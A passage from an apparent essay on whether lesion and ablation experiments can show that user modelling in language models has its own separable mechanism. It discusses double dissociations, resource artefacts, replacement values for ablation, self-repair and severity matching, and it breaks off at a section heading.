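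The complaint about definitions is justified. Bullinaria points out that a module, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor defines it, is innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while Coltheart's modules don't need to have any of these properties. He suggests avoiding the word "module" and describing what models do instead.

Some of the disagreement about Plaut's network is likewise about terminology. Bullinaria replies to Plaut that the two lesion sites differ in how much they contribute to reading each kind of word, so it is easy to see why damaging them has opposite effects. He thinks the only dispute is whether to call the sites modules.

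Juola and Plunkett also accept that the sites differ in function. Because every unit in the network works in the same way, they object to the further inference that the brain must use two types of computation. This inference matters in debates about whether people form regular past tenses by rule and irregular ones from memory. It matters much less for user modelling, because a separable user model could consist of attention heads that do the same kind of computation as all the others.

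### Graded reliance

Even if Bullinaria is right about it, Plaut's network remains a counterexample to separability as defined here. The lesions showed that two sites do different work, but the network has no site that only one kind of word uses.

Concrete words also need the direct pathway, but they tolerate more damage to it than abstract words do. Removing 20% of the connections from letters into the pathway leaves concrete words at 53%, which looks like partial sparing, but removing 70% leaves them at 7% and abstract words at about 2%.

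Requiring the spared ability to stay close to normal would exclude Plaut's average results, because accuracy on the better-preserved words still fell from nearly 100% to 53% after one lesion and 43% after the other. It would also exclude PW and CAV. But this requirement is not enough, as a small invented example shows.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions of two parts that remain intact, and suppose that the strength of the network's signal for the correct answer is

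$$0.8a + 0.2b \ \text{ on task 1}, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b \ \text{ on task 2}.$$

Both tasks use both parts. Destroying half of the first part gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, which reduces the signal to 0.6 on task 1 and 0.9 on task 2. If the network answers correctly exactly when the signal is above 0.85, it fails task 1 completely and performs perfectly on task 2. Destroying half of the second part instead makes it fail task 2 completely and perform perfectly on task 1.

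Two tasks that share every part would show a perfect double dissociation if we measured only accuracy. A more sensitive measure would reveal the sharing, because the signal for the spared task has fallen by a tenth. For a language model, this measure can be the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which may drop well before the answer changes.

The result also depends on the size of the lesion. Removing the first part entirely would leave a signal of 0.8 on task 2, and the network would fail that task as well. If task 2 did not use the first part, the network could still perform it after the removal. Experimenters can therefore increase the damage and see whether the spared ability declines. But a decline would not prove that the ability uses the part, because a large ablation may disturb the rest of the network.

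User modelling could rely more heavily than a comparison skill on some shared part, for much the same reason that concrete words rely on clean-up. Users tend to reveal themselves through many small hints, such as their vocabulary, the shops they mention and the time they eat dinner, while the conversation may describe the neighbour in only one explicit phrase. Suppose the model has components that combine weak hints about anything and others that retrieve explicit statements. Damage to the first group would mainly impair inferences about the user, and damage to the second would mainly impair answers about the neighbour. The double dissociation would be real and repeatable, but it would separate combining hints from retrieving statements, and neither group of components would be specific to the user.

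## Which patterns of damage rule out a shared mechanism

Some researchers accept the counterexamples but still think that certain patterns of damage are strong evidence against a shared mechanism. They work out which results a shared mechanism can produce and look for results outside that range. Shallice took this position in his 1988 book. According to Bullinaria, he listed several non-modular systems that can show double dissociations, but saw no sign that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. In such a network, each ability depends on many units and each unit serves many abilities.

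The arguments that followed are rigorous, and they can rule out the theory that two abilities depend on a single quantity, such as the number of working units. But ruling out that theory does not show that the abilities use different parts.

### One resource, two tasks

A resource artefact is an apparent dissociation that arises because two tasks draw differently on one shared resource. Suppose that two tasks depend on an amount $r$, such as the number of units that still work after a lesion, and that their scores are $g_1(r)$ and $g_2(r)$. More of the resource never hurts, so both curves rise, but they can have different shapes. Task 1 might be nearly perfect until the resource runs short and then collapse, while task 2 declines steadily:

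| Invented figures | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A (80% of the resource left) | 90% | 70% |
| Lesion B (40% of the resource left) | 20% | 45% |

A single resource explains all four scores, even though lesion A seems to affect mainly task 2 and lesion B mainly task 1. Two patients with these scores would each be better at the task the other found harder. One resource can produce this pattern because the two curves cross somewhere between 40% and 80%.

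Lesion A also leaves the network better than lesion B does at both tasks, and this is no accident. If A leaves at least as much of the resource, so that $r_A \ge r_B$, then because both curves rise,

$$g_1(r_A) \ge g_1(r_B) \quad\text{and}\quad g_2(r_A) \ge g_2(r_B).$$

A single resource therefore can't produce a full crossover, in which one lesion leaves the network worse at task 1 but better at task 2 than the other lesion does. The ideal result for user modelling described earlier is a full crossover, because lesion A did more harm to user modelling than lesion B did, and less harm to the comparison skill. The scores of KT and WB also cross over fully, as do those of PW and CAV.

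The test compares the two lesions on the same task, rather than the two tasks after the same lesion. It works whatever the shapes of the curves, but it assumes that damage changes only one quantity. Plaut's network can produce a full crossover, even though concrete and abstract words both use its direct pathway and its clean-up loop, because the strengths of the pathway and the loop are two separate quantities.

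### Points lost are not comparable across tasks

Comparing two tasks after the same lesion has a second problem, which is that equal damage need not cost equal numbers of percentage points. A common way to describe performance is by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Suppose that a lesion lowers the log-odds by 1.5 on two tasks:

| | Before | After | Points lost |
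|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task: accuracy | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| Easier task: log-odds | 2.94 | 1.44 | |
| Harder task: accuracy | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Harder task: log-odds | 0.41 | −1.09 | |

The lesion did more than twice as much harm to the harder task when measured by accuracy, but equal harm to both tasks when measured by log-odds. Which scale is right depends on how the quantity inside the network translates into answers, which the experimenter usually doesn't know.

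Matching the two tasks at 80% before the lesion removes this discrepancy, but others remain. If one test offers five answers and the other offers two, a lesion that completely removes both abilities would lower the first score to about 20% and the second only to about 50%, so the first ability would appear twice as badly damaged.

*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) assumes only that a score always rises or always falls as whatever it measures increases. It shows that under this assumption no pattern in a single score can establish two modules, even if two experimental factors interact strongly. A single module could have produced any order of the conditions from lowest score to highest. Two scores are more informative because the same order has to account for both.

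Changing the scale can change the size of a full crossover but cannot remove it, as long as the new scale preserves the order of scores within each task. For example, if the user-modelling score is lower after lesion A than after lesion B in percentage points, it is also lower in log-odds.

### When damage can help

The resource argument assumes that losing some of the resource never improves a score, but this can fail. Suppose a language model often confuses the user with a neighbour the user describes, and the confusion depends only on how strongly the model tends to attribute whatever it reads to the user. Weakening this tendency makes answers about the user worse and answers about the neighbour better. Two lesions that weakened it by different amounts would therefore produce a full crossover from a single quantity.

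Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed testing for a reversed association, a pattern of scores on two tasks that no single rising or falling curve can fit. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, break this pattern down into two findings. Between one pair of conditions, both scores change in the same direction. Between another pair, which may share a condition with the first, one score rises and the other falls.

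To see why one quantity can't do this, write the scores as $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$, where each function either always rises or always falls. Then

$$t_2 = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\big),$$

so $t_2$ must also always rise or always fall with $t_1$. If we plot each condition as a point, with one task on each axis, the points have to lie on a curve that never turns back. Two points always do. A reversed association needs at least three, and it is a stricter requirement than a full crossover for that reason.

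The undamaged network counts as a condition, so testing two lesions gives three data points. In the ideal result, both skills start at 80%. Lesion A lowers user modelling to 40% and the comparison skill to 76%, while lesion B lowers them to 75% and 45%. This pattern is a reversed association because both skills fall from the undamaged network to lesion A, but from lesion A to lesion B user modelling rises and the comparison skill falls.

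Whether the damage rules out a shared mechanism depends on the lesions' small side effects. Suppose lesion A had left the comparison skill at exactly 80%, and lesion B had left user modelling at exactly 80%. The double dissociation would look cleaner, but the tendency to attribute things to the user could explain it. The undamaged model would have a moderate tendency and would answer both kinds of question well. Lesion A would weaken the tendency, and lesion B would strengthen it by removing something that normally holds it back. Each skill would suffer from a change in one direction and be unaffected by a change in the other.

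It therefore matters whether the small drops are real, and finding out takes many questions. If we treat the scores as independent samples, a fall from 80% to 75% is about 2.7 standard errors with 1,000 questions per task, but less than one with 100.

A better solution is to make both lesions in the same copy of the network, which neurologists could not have done with KT and WB. If the lesions push a single tendency in opposite directions, they should partly cancel. If they damage two different things, both skills should fall below their levels in the undamaged network, to perhaps 40% and 45%. Because the two single lesions would still differ in opposite directions on the two skills, the joint fall would complete the reversed association. Combining the lesions is one of the designs Henson recommends, in which each of two factors affects only one of two measures.

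### What a reversed association leaves open

If a single quantity can't explain the results, at least two must be involved, but these need not be a mechanism for user modelling and a mechanism for the comparison skill. In the example, one could be the tendency to attribute things to the user and the other how well the network works overall. Almost any lesion does some general harm, which would lower both scores and so produce the positive part of a reversed association. Experimenters can reduce this problem by comparing lesions that disturb the model's general output equally.

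Kadlec and van Rooij examine seven kinds of model, with one process or two, shared or unshared, under increasingly strict assumptions about how the scores depend on the processes. A model in which both tasks use both processes is compatible with a reversed association under every set of assumptions they consider. A reversed association therefore never shows that user modelling is separable in the sense used here, which requires it to depend on some part that the comparison skill doesn't use.

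The two processes need not vary independently, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. In Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, the score on one task is $p_1 + p_2$, but the second process depends entirely on the first, through $p_2 = -p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. If the score on the other task rises with $p_1$, both scores rise up to that point, and then one falls while the other keeps rising. The experimenter can infer that the processes vary independently only under the strict assumption that everything rises together, and under that assumption a full crossover would already have been enough to reject a single process.

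Shallice's own example of a system without modules is also compatible with a reversed association. Damage to different parts of the visual cortex causes blindness in different parts of the visual field, but the cortex is a continuous map with no boundaries dividing it into modules. Its parts are separable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there must be two of them.

### Why double dissociations fade in large networks

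In practice, random damage to a large distributed network acts almost as if it involved only one quantity, even though a lesion can remove any combination of the network's thousands of connection weights.

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), Bullinaria and Chater damaged small networks trained on two tasks and considered how the results might scale up. They published a fuller study in 1995, which Bullinaria later extended. Bullinaria's demonstration network has 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learns to turn one ten-digit binary string into another. It trains on 200 regular items, whose correct output is the input with its digits rearranged in one of two fixed ways, and 20 irregular items, whose correct output is an arbitrary string. Half the items of each kind appear 20 times as often in training as the other half.

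Regular items are easier to learn because the small weight changes from training on one tend to suit the rest, while those for irregular items tend to cancel out. In Bullinaria's word-reading network, extra training on *dint* improved the pronunciation of *tint*, extra training on *pint* made it worse, and extra training on *comb* made little difference. Frequent items are also easier to learn because the network trains on them more.

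By the end of training, regular and frequent items produce output signals well past the threshold for a correct answer. Damage pulls these signals back towards the threshold, so the items the network learned first are generally the last it loses. In the 1995 study, Bullinaria and Chater tried removing hidden units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights and adding random noise. Each method produced much the same pattern, which was only a single dissociation, with regular items surviving more damage than irregular ones.

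They did find double dissociations in smaller networks, but these disappeared as the networks grew. Bullinaria explains this using the share of an output signal that comes from one hidden unit, which he calls its contribution ratio:

$$C = \frac{w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}x_k}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to output $i$. Suppose an output receives contributions of 5, −4 and 2 from three units, for a total of 3. The first unit's ratio to the total is 5/3, so removing it changes the total to −2 and reverses the answer. A few such chance reversals can produce a dissociation in either direction, because each unit is effectively a small module. If a hundred units contribute 0.03 each instead, losing any one of them makes almost no difference.

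In Bullinaria's version with 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the total, but with 100 hidden units, very few were. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for its task before such accidents stop mattering. The network that Juola and Plunkett damaged had 200 hidden units, which may be too few by this standard, since forming English plurals and past tenses is much harder than rearranging ten digits.

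Removing random connections from a large enough network barely changes the average contribution of those that remain, so if a fraction $\alpha$ of the connections survives, every output signal shrinks to about $\alpha$ times its original size. Bullinaria points out that multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ would have the same effect. Random lesions then differ only in $\alpha$, which is a single resource of the kind discussed above, and a single resource can't produce a full crossover.

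### A double dissociation from two kinds of damage

Bullinaria found an exception to his own result while examining a study that seemed to contradict it. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that damage to her past-tense network affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria argues that the effect of frequency had outweighed the effect of regularity.

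He then trained his network on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, the effects of frequency and regularity roughly balanced. The network then lost mostly regular items after a little damage and mostly irregular ones after a lot.

With only one kind of damage, he could have produced no more than a resource artefact, because further damage would have lowered both scores. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected regular and irregular items at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, he obtained a full crossover from a distributed network with 100 hidden units and no separate parts for the two kinds of item.

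Bullinaria thinks such a careful balance may be natural enough to matter in language. Rare irregular words tend to become regular or fall out of use, so the surviving irregular words are mostly frequent, and the two effects oppose each other.

User modelling might involve a similar balance. A language model is trained on books and articles about far more people than it encounters as users, but its chatbot training gives it concentrated practice at adapting to users. If experimenters damage one proposed component by deleting a direction and another by setting heads to zero, the two lesions differ in kind as well as location. Applying the same kind of lesion to both components at several strengths would make this explanation easier to exclude.

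### Do language models degrade like large distributed networks?

Given Bullinaria and Chater's result, a double dissociation in a language model would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism if the model were distributed in the same sense as their networks. Modern models are far larger than those networks, but size alone doesn't show that they are distributed in this sense. That depends on how many units contribute to a given answer and how evenly.

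In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one of seven matrices in a single layer, four in the attention block and three in the MLP block. Another language model then checked the outputs for 21 symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

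The two kinds of lesion did similar amounts of harm, with at least one symptom appearing in 57% of replies after attention lesions and 59% after MLP lesions. The mix of symptoms differed slightly. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, and attention lesions to relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, rising to 8.1 when the lesion removed the whole matrix.

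The tests described above are hard to apply to symptom rates because these need not rise steadily with damage. Some lesions left a model producing only punctuation, so it could not make a false start. If a symptom first became more common and then less common as damage increased, even a reversed association would not rule out a single quantity. Roll and colleagues partly address this by comparing lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, and the difference between attention and MLP lesions remained. They acknowledge that they could not perfectly match the lesions' effects on the model.

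In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging one matrix in one layer produced no detectable symptoms, so Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once. Removing 25% of one MLP matrix across those layers caused repetitive loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the same damage to an attention matrix. The larger model may be more resilient because its work is spread over more parts, or the symptoms may be too coarse to register small losses. A change in the probability of the correct answer might reveal such losses.

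### Redundancy alongside critical circuits

A model that withstands most lesions can still be vulnerable to a few. The October 2026 paper *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* notes that researchers can remove most of a model's attention heads with little loss, yet removing a handful of critical neurons can reduce its output to repetitive noise. The average unit in such a model contributes little, but a few contribute a great deal. An experimenter would therefore need to calculate contribution ratios for the particular units lesioned and the particular answers tested.

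The paper reports a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble the speech of a patient with aphasia. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They removed heads until a classifier trained on patients' speech classified the answer as more likely than not to come from a patient with a particular type of aphasia, such as Broca's, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical. They then restored any heads that didn't need to be removed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. In one case, removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its story to a few broken phrases, although its output still confirmed that it knew the story.

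Lesions for Broca's aphasia and for Wernicke's, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense, shared many heads, so they may not reveal two circuits. For the same model and story, the median overlap was 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times what chance would produce. When removing a single head made the speech more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made it more like Wernicke's too.

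The type of deficit also did not carry over to new prompts. The lesioned models still produced damaged language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the type of aphasia the search had targeted. Most of the difference between the two lesions was therefore specific to the answers the researchers had used to find them. This result in language models shows why a dissociation found by searching needs to be tested on new material.

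Searching also undermines the protection that size gives. Bullinaria and Chater's lesions were random, whereas ablation researchers choose their targets. Suppose that 1,000 units contribute to two tasks, and that their contributions to each vary independently along a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. No unit dominates, and nearly every unit serves both tasks. The effects of removing 100 units would be roughly as follows:

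| Invented network: signal lost | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random units | 10% | 10% |
| 100 units that most favour task 1 | 16% | 4% |
| 100 units that most favour task 2 | 4% | 16% |

Random lesions would typically produce losses that vary by only about half a percentage point, but chosen lesions produce a full crossover and, together with the undamaged network, a reversed association. If each task fails once it has lost a tenth of its signal, the accuracy scores will show a perfect double dissociation. This network would easily pass Bullinaria's test for being distributed, and its double dissociation would replicate on new questions as long as the contributions stayed the same.

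As with the two-part network discussed earlier, a larger lesion would reveal the sharing, because removing the 500 units that most favour task 1 would also remove about 36% of task 2's signal.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per answer

In a distributed network, as defined here, each ability depends on many units, and each unit contributes to many abilities. Research from late 2026 suggests that the first property holds for language models, while the second is in dispute.

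In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are far easier to understand than researchers had believed. Treating positive and negative activations separately, he estimates from early checks of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and how much weight faint activations get.

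The essay divided researchers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people currently understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Anthropic's research supports a narrower version of Cammarata's claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was distributed but still interpretable.

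Measurements of how many neurons a model needs at once support the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse and concisely describable. They tested a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

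inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in one sense and more distributed in another. For lesion experiments, the number is probably more relevant, because an answer that draws on more neurons will usually depend less on each of them.

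Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one function can serve many abilities. A neuron that represents France could help a model infer that its user is French, answer questions about a French neighbour and name France's capital. It would be easy to interpret but wouldn't help separate user modelling from the other two abilities. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that further training reuses functions that neurons already had. If chatbot training does the same when it teaches a model to adapt to its users, much of user modelling may depend on neurons that originally represented people in general.

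## Whether an ablation removes only what it targets

Farah and other critics doubt that damage to one part of the brain leaves the other parts working as before. In a language model, the experimenter decides what an ablation does and can measure what else it changes.

As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation replaces that output with another value, which can have its own effects.

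### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input chosen at random.

An attention head might output 11 along some direction when the user is French and 9 otherwise. Zero ablation would give the later layers a 0, although they never received less than 9 in training. Any unrelated ability that depends on a steady value of about 10 would then suffer too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, the part that could distinguish one user from another.

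Mean ablation would set this head's output to about 10, which is closer to normal, but the head doesn't output 10 for any real user. Resample ablation uses a value that the head does output, but takes it from another user's conversation, so the model may respond to a Parisian as if they were visiting from Osaka.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, prefer to replace a unit's activation with its value from another example. They argue that performance may drop after zero ablation because zero is an abnormal value, not because the unit is important, and that mean activations can be abnormal too. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the component carried, from spoofing, in which the replacement adds false information. Using a value from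 another example can still cause spoofing, because the value may be normal in itself but contradict what other heads supply, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the current input, so they attribute any harm the usual methods do beyond this minimum to spoofing. They tested the small model GPT-2 on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives something away, and the model must name John as the recipient. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from these three methods came from the replacement values they used.

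To test a double dissociation with this method, the experimenter should use the same replacement constant for both tasks. The best constant depends on the task, so using one for user modelling and another for the comparison skill would mean comparing two different lesions.

The choice of replacement can matter much more when the lesion covers most of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the effect of removing the components that a prediction needed varied by no more than seven points across the three replacements. But when the experiment kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros looked better because they also removed components that opposed the answer.

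A lesion can also remove too much because the part is too large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and measured how much each circuit mattered for every task. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. For most tasks, these lesions did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so the circuits were important but not specific to their tasks. The circuits shared many MLP blocks.

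Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but they left out most of the neurons used for any one answer. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. A lesion to these neurons may spare a skill because each answer can draw on many other neurons. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so the abnormal activations created by setting values to zero are not the main explanation.

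### Projecting out a direction

Directional projection, which Yan and colleagues used on demographic cues, can be written as the ablation formula given earlier with an adjustable strength $a$:

$$h' = (I - a\,vv^\top)h.$$

Since $v$ has length one, multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ shows what happens to the activation's coordinate along $v$:

$$v^\top h' = (1-a)\,v^\top h.$$

If the coordinate starts at 4, then $a = 1$ changes it to 0, $a = 1.5$ to −2 and $a = 2$ to −4.

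The edit multiplies the coordinate by $1-a$, so it is an ablation only when $a = 1$. With any other value, dividing by $1-a$ recovers the original coordinate, so the information is still there. When $a$ is greater than 1, the coordinate also changes sign. If positive values represent experts and negative values novices, $a = 2$ makes an expert's representation look like that of an equally clear novice. Worse replies to experts would then show that the direction can influence the model, as in steering, but not that the model had lost its information about the user.

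Even $a = 1$ may not be neutral. Suppose novices have a coordinate of about 10 and experts about 14. Projection sets both to 0, which is further from the experts' coordinate than any normal novice's is. With equal numbers of each, subtracting only the deviation from the mean coordinate would set both to about 12 instead. This is the equivalent of mean ablation for a direction.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which applies the projection with $a = 1$ at every layer and token position. Applying it only once would let later layers write the same information back, but applying it everywhere is more likely to impair other abilities.

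One control is to project out a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this control when studying a response pattern it calls derailing. Removing the fitted direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction resulted in 19 and 23 derailed responses, even though it changed the wording of most responses.

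The random lesion shows that intervening alone does not stop the derailing, but it was probably milder than the lesion of the learned direction. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions contains on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, while a learned direction may contain far more. Changed wording is weak evidence that the two lesions disturbed the model equally, because one different word early in a response can alter everything after it.

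### Self-repair and redundancy

Ablations can also do less than they appear to. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) drew attention to self-repair, in which later layers make up for some of what a removed part contributed. The paper illustrates the problem with a toy model whose output is

$$y = x + f(x,u),$$

where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$. Suppose that $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, but becomes $u$ if anything changes $x$. Setting $x$ to 0 then leaves the output at $u$. The ablation has no effect, although $x$ alone had produced the answer in the intact model. It would also have no effect if $f = -x$, because the later part would always erase whatever $x$ contributed.

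*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed self-repair partly to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later components use it, and partly to a few late neurons. It concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single mechanism, which is already active before the ablation.

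Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually varied the signal from these neurons, rather than deleting it, and measured the response of 81 neurons and other directions downstream. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these, which they call counterweights, opposed it. Deleting the main neurons leaves the counterweights with no signal to oppose, and their reduced opposition looks like compensation.

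A skill could survive an ablation if another part of the model compensates for the part removed. Suppose part A adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and part B adds 6 minus 0.6 times whatever A adds. In the intact model, B adds nothing, so the total is 10. Without A, B adds 6. If the model needs a score of 5 to answer correctly, it still succeeds, although A supplied the whole score before the ablation.

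Ahmad and colleagues also place different ablations on one scale. They compare an activation with its value on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer. A dose of $+1$ is the normal value, $-1$ is the value from the matched prompt and 0 is the midpoint. If $m$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the matched value minus the normal one, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

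In the imaginary head above, the value is 11 for a French user and 9 for a matched user from elsewhere, so $m = 10$ and, for the French user, $\Delta = -2$. Zero ablation is then a dose of −10, which is ten times as far from the midpoint as swapping the two users' values. For the other user, $\Delta = 2$, so the same ablation is a dose of +10 and exaggerates the normal signal. An experimenter trying to remove the user's nationality would therefore have opposite effects on the two groups.

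Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, with a one-word answer, so counterweights may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed each of ten information-retrieval heads in turn from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Backup heads then contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied words stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so their response probably depends on other components between them and the retrieval heads.

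Corrections between layers are also common in models without lesions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal grew when they amplified the earlier layer's contribution. When they removed that contribution, the next layer often added something similar, especially early in the model. They warn that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state, so this replacement may be a separate process from the reversal. Their results suggest that a probe may detect information about the user that the next layer then cancels.

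Redundancy is simpler, because several heads may do the same work all along. Ablating each head alone would then make all of them look unimportant. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested heads that help models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Ablating them in a model with 410 million parameters had a small effect on average across layers and no clear effect at the best-performing layer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup heads more reliably by first removing the main heads and then measuring how much each remaining head matters. On the task with Mary and John, ordinary single ablations ranked a known backup head above another head 60–75% of the time, depending on the replacement value. Removing the main heads first raised this to 94–97%.

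Backups can produce a false double dissociation. Suppose user modelling and a comparison skill both use heads P and Q, but P has a backup only for user modelling and Q has a backup only for the comparison skill. Ablating P will then impair only the comparison skill, and ablating Q will impair only user modelling. As in Chater's blackboard example, the two skills use the same parts in normal operation, so neither has a separable mechanism. Ablating either head together with its backup would impair both skills, revealing that both normally depend on that head.

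### Matching lesions for severity

Severity matching means comparing lesions that disturb the model's general output equally. Otherwise, a fragile skill can look selectively impaired just because one lesion was more severe. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) used this method to try to test whether reading and writing can fail separately in small language models, as they do in some patients.

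Each lesion removed one attention head, attention block or MLP block. The reading score measured how strongly the model preferred a correct written form to a competitor. The writing score measured how close the correct form came to being the model's first choice. Saldaña Ulloa measured severity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the lesion. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, it is

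$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence from the model's original output distribution to its distribution after the lesion is zero if the lesion changes nothing. If the model originally gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the lesion makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.19 nats.

The study also accounted for two sources of chance results. A paired bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test items, keeping each item's scores together, to show how much the result depends on which items were in the test. A step-down permutation test corrects for searching through hundreds of components. It shuffles the data many times to remove any real selectivity and records the highest selectivity score each time. A component passes only if its score exceeds nearly all of these maxima. The test then sets aside the components that pass and repeats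 the comparison for the rest.

Despite these precautions, Saldaña Ulloa withdrew both of the main measures. The first was an index of how selectively each lesion damaged reading or writing. A few lesions did far more harm than the rest, and in GPT-2 the largest loss in the writing score was more than 100 times the median loss. Subtracting the reading and writing losses therefore mostly measured whichever was larger, even after three attempts to put them on a common scale. The size of the resulting indices correlated with total damage at 0.88 to 0.97, and the indices flagged the largest lesions as selective.

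Replacing each loss with its rank among all the lesions solved this problem. For losses $x$ and $y$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(x-y,\;x+y) = \mathrm{var}(x)-\mathrm{var}(y),$$

and ranks have equal variances, so the difference no longer depended on total damage. But a difference in ranks can't exceed 1 on the study's scale, and the highest score in shuffled data already reached 0.96. That left almost no room for a genuinely selective lesion to stand out.

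The second measure was the correlation between reading and writing losses across lesions of similar severity. It was positive in all three models tested, at 0.22 to 0.48, but part of it came from a term that the two scores share. It is therefore weaker evidence that the two abilities fail together than it seemed. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the log-probabilities of the correct form, its competitor and the model's first choice, the reading score is $a-b$ and the writing score is $a-c$, so any lesion that changes $a$ changes both. Changes in $a$ alone accounted for 57% of the variance in reading losses and 96% of the variance in writing losses. Algebraically removing the shared term reduced the correlation to a marginal 0.13.

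The same mistake could create a false dissociation in a test of user modelling. If the scores were $a-b$ for one skill and $b-c$ for the other, any change in $b$ would make one skill look better and the other worse. Asking about the user and the neighbour in separate prompts avoids this, because the scores then come from different distributions.

An earlier version of the study had a more basic fault, because its tests made half of the double dissociation impossible whatever the lesions did. A model that writes the correct token must have ranked it above every other token, including the competitor, so it can't pass the writing test while failing the reading test.

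### Four tests of the same attention heads

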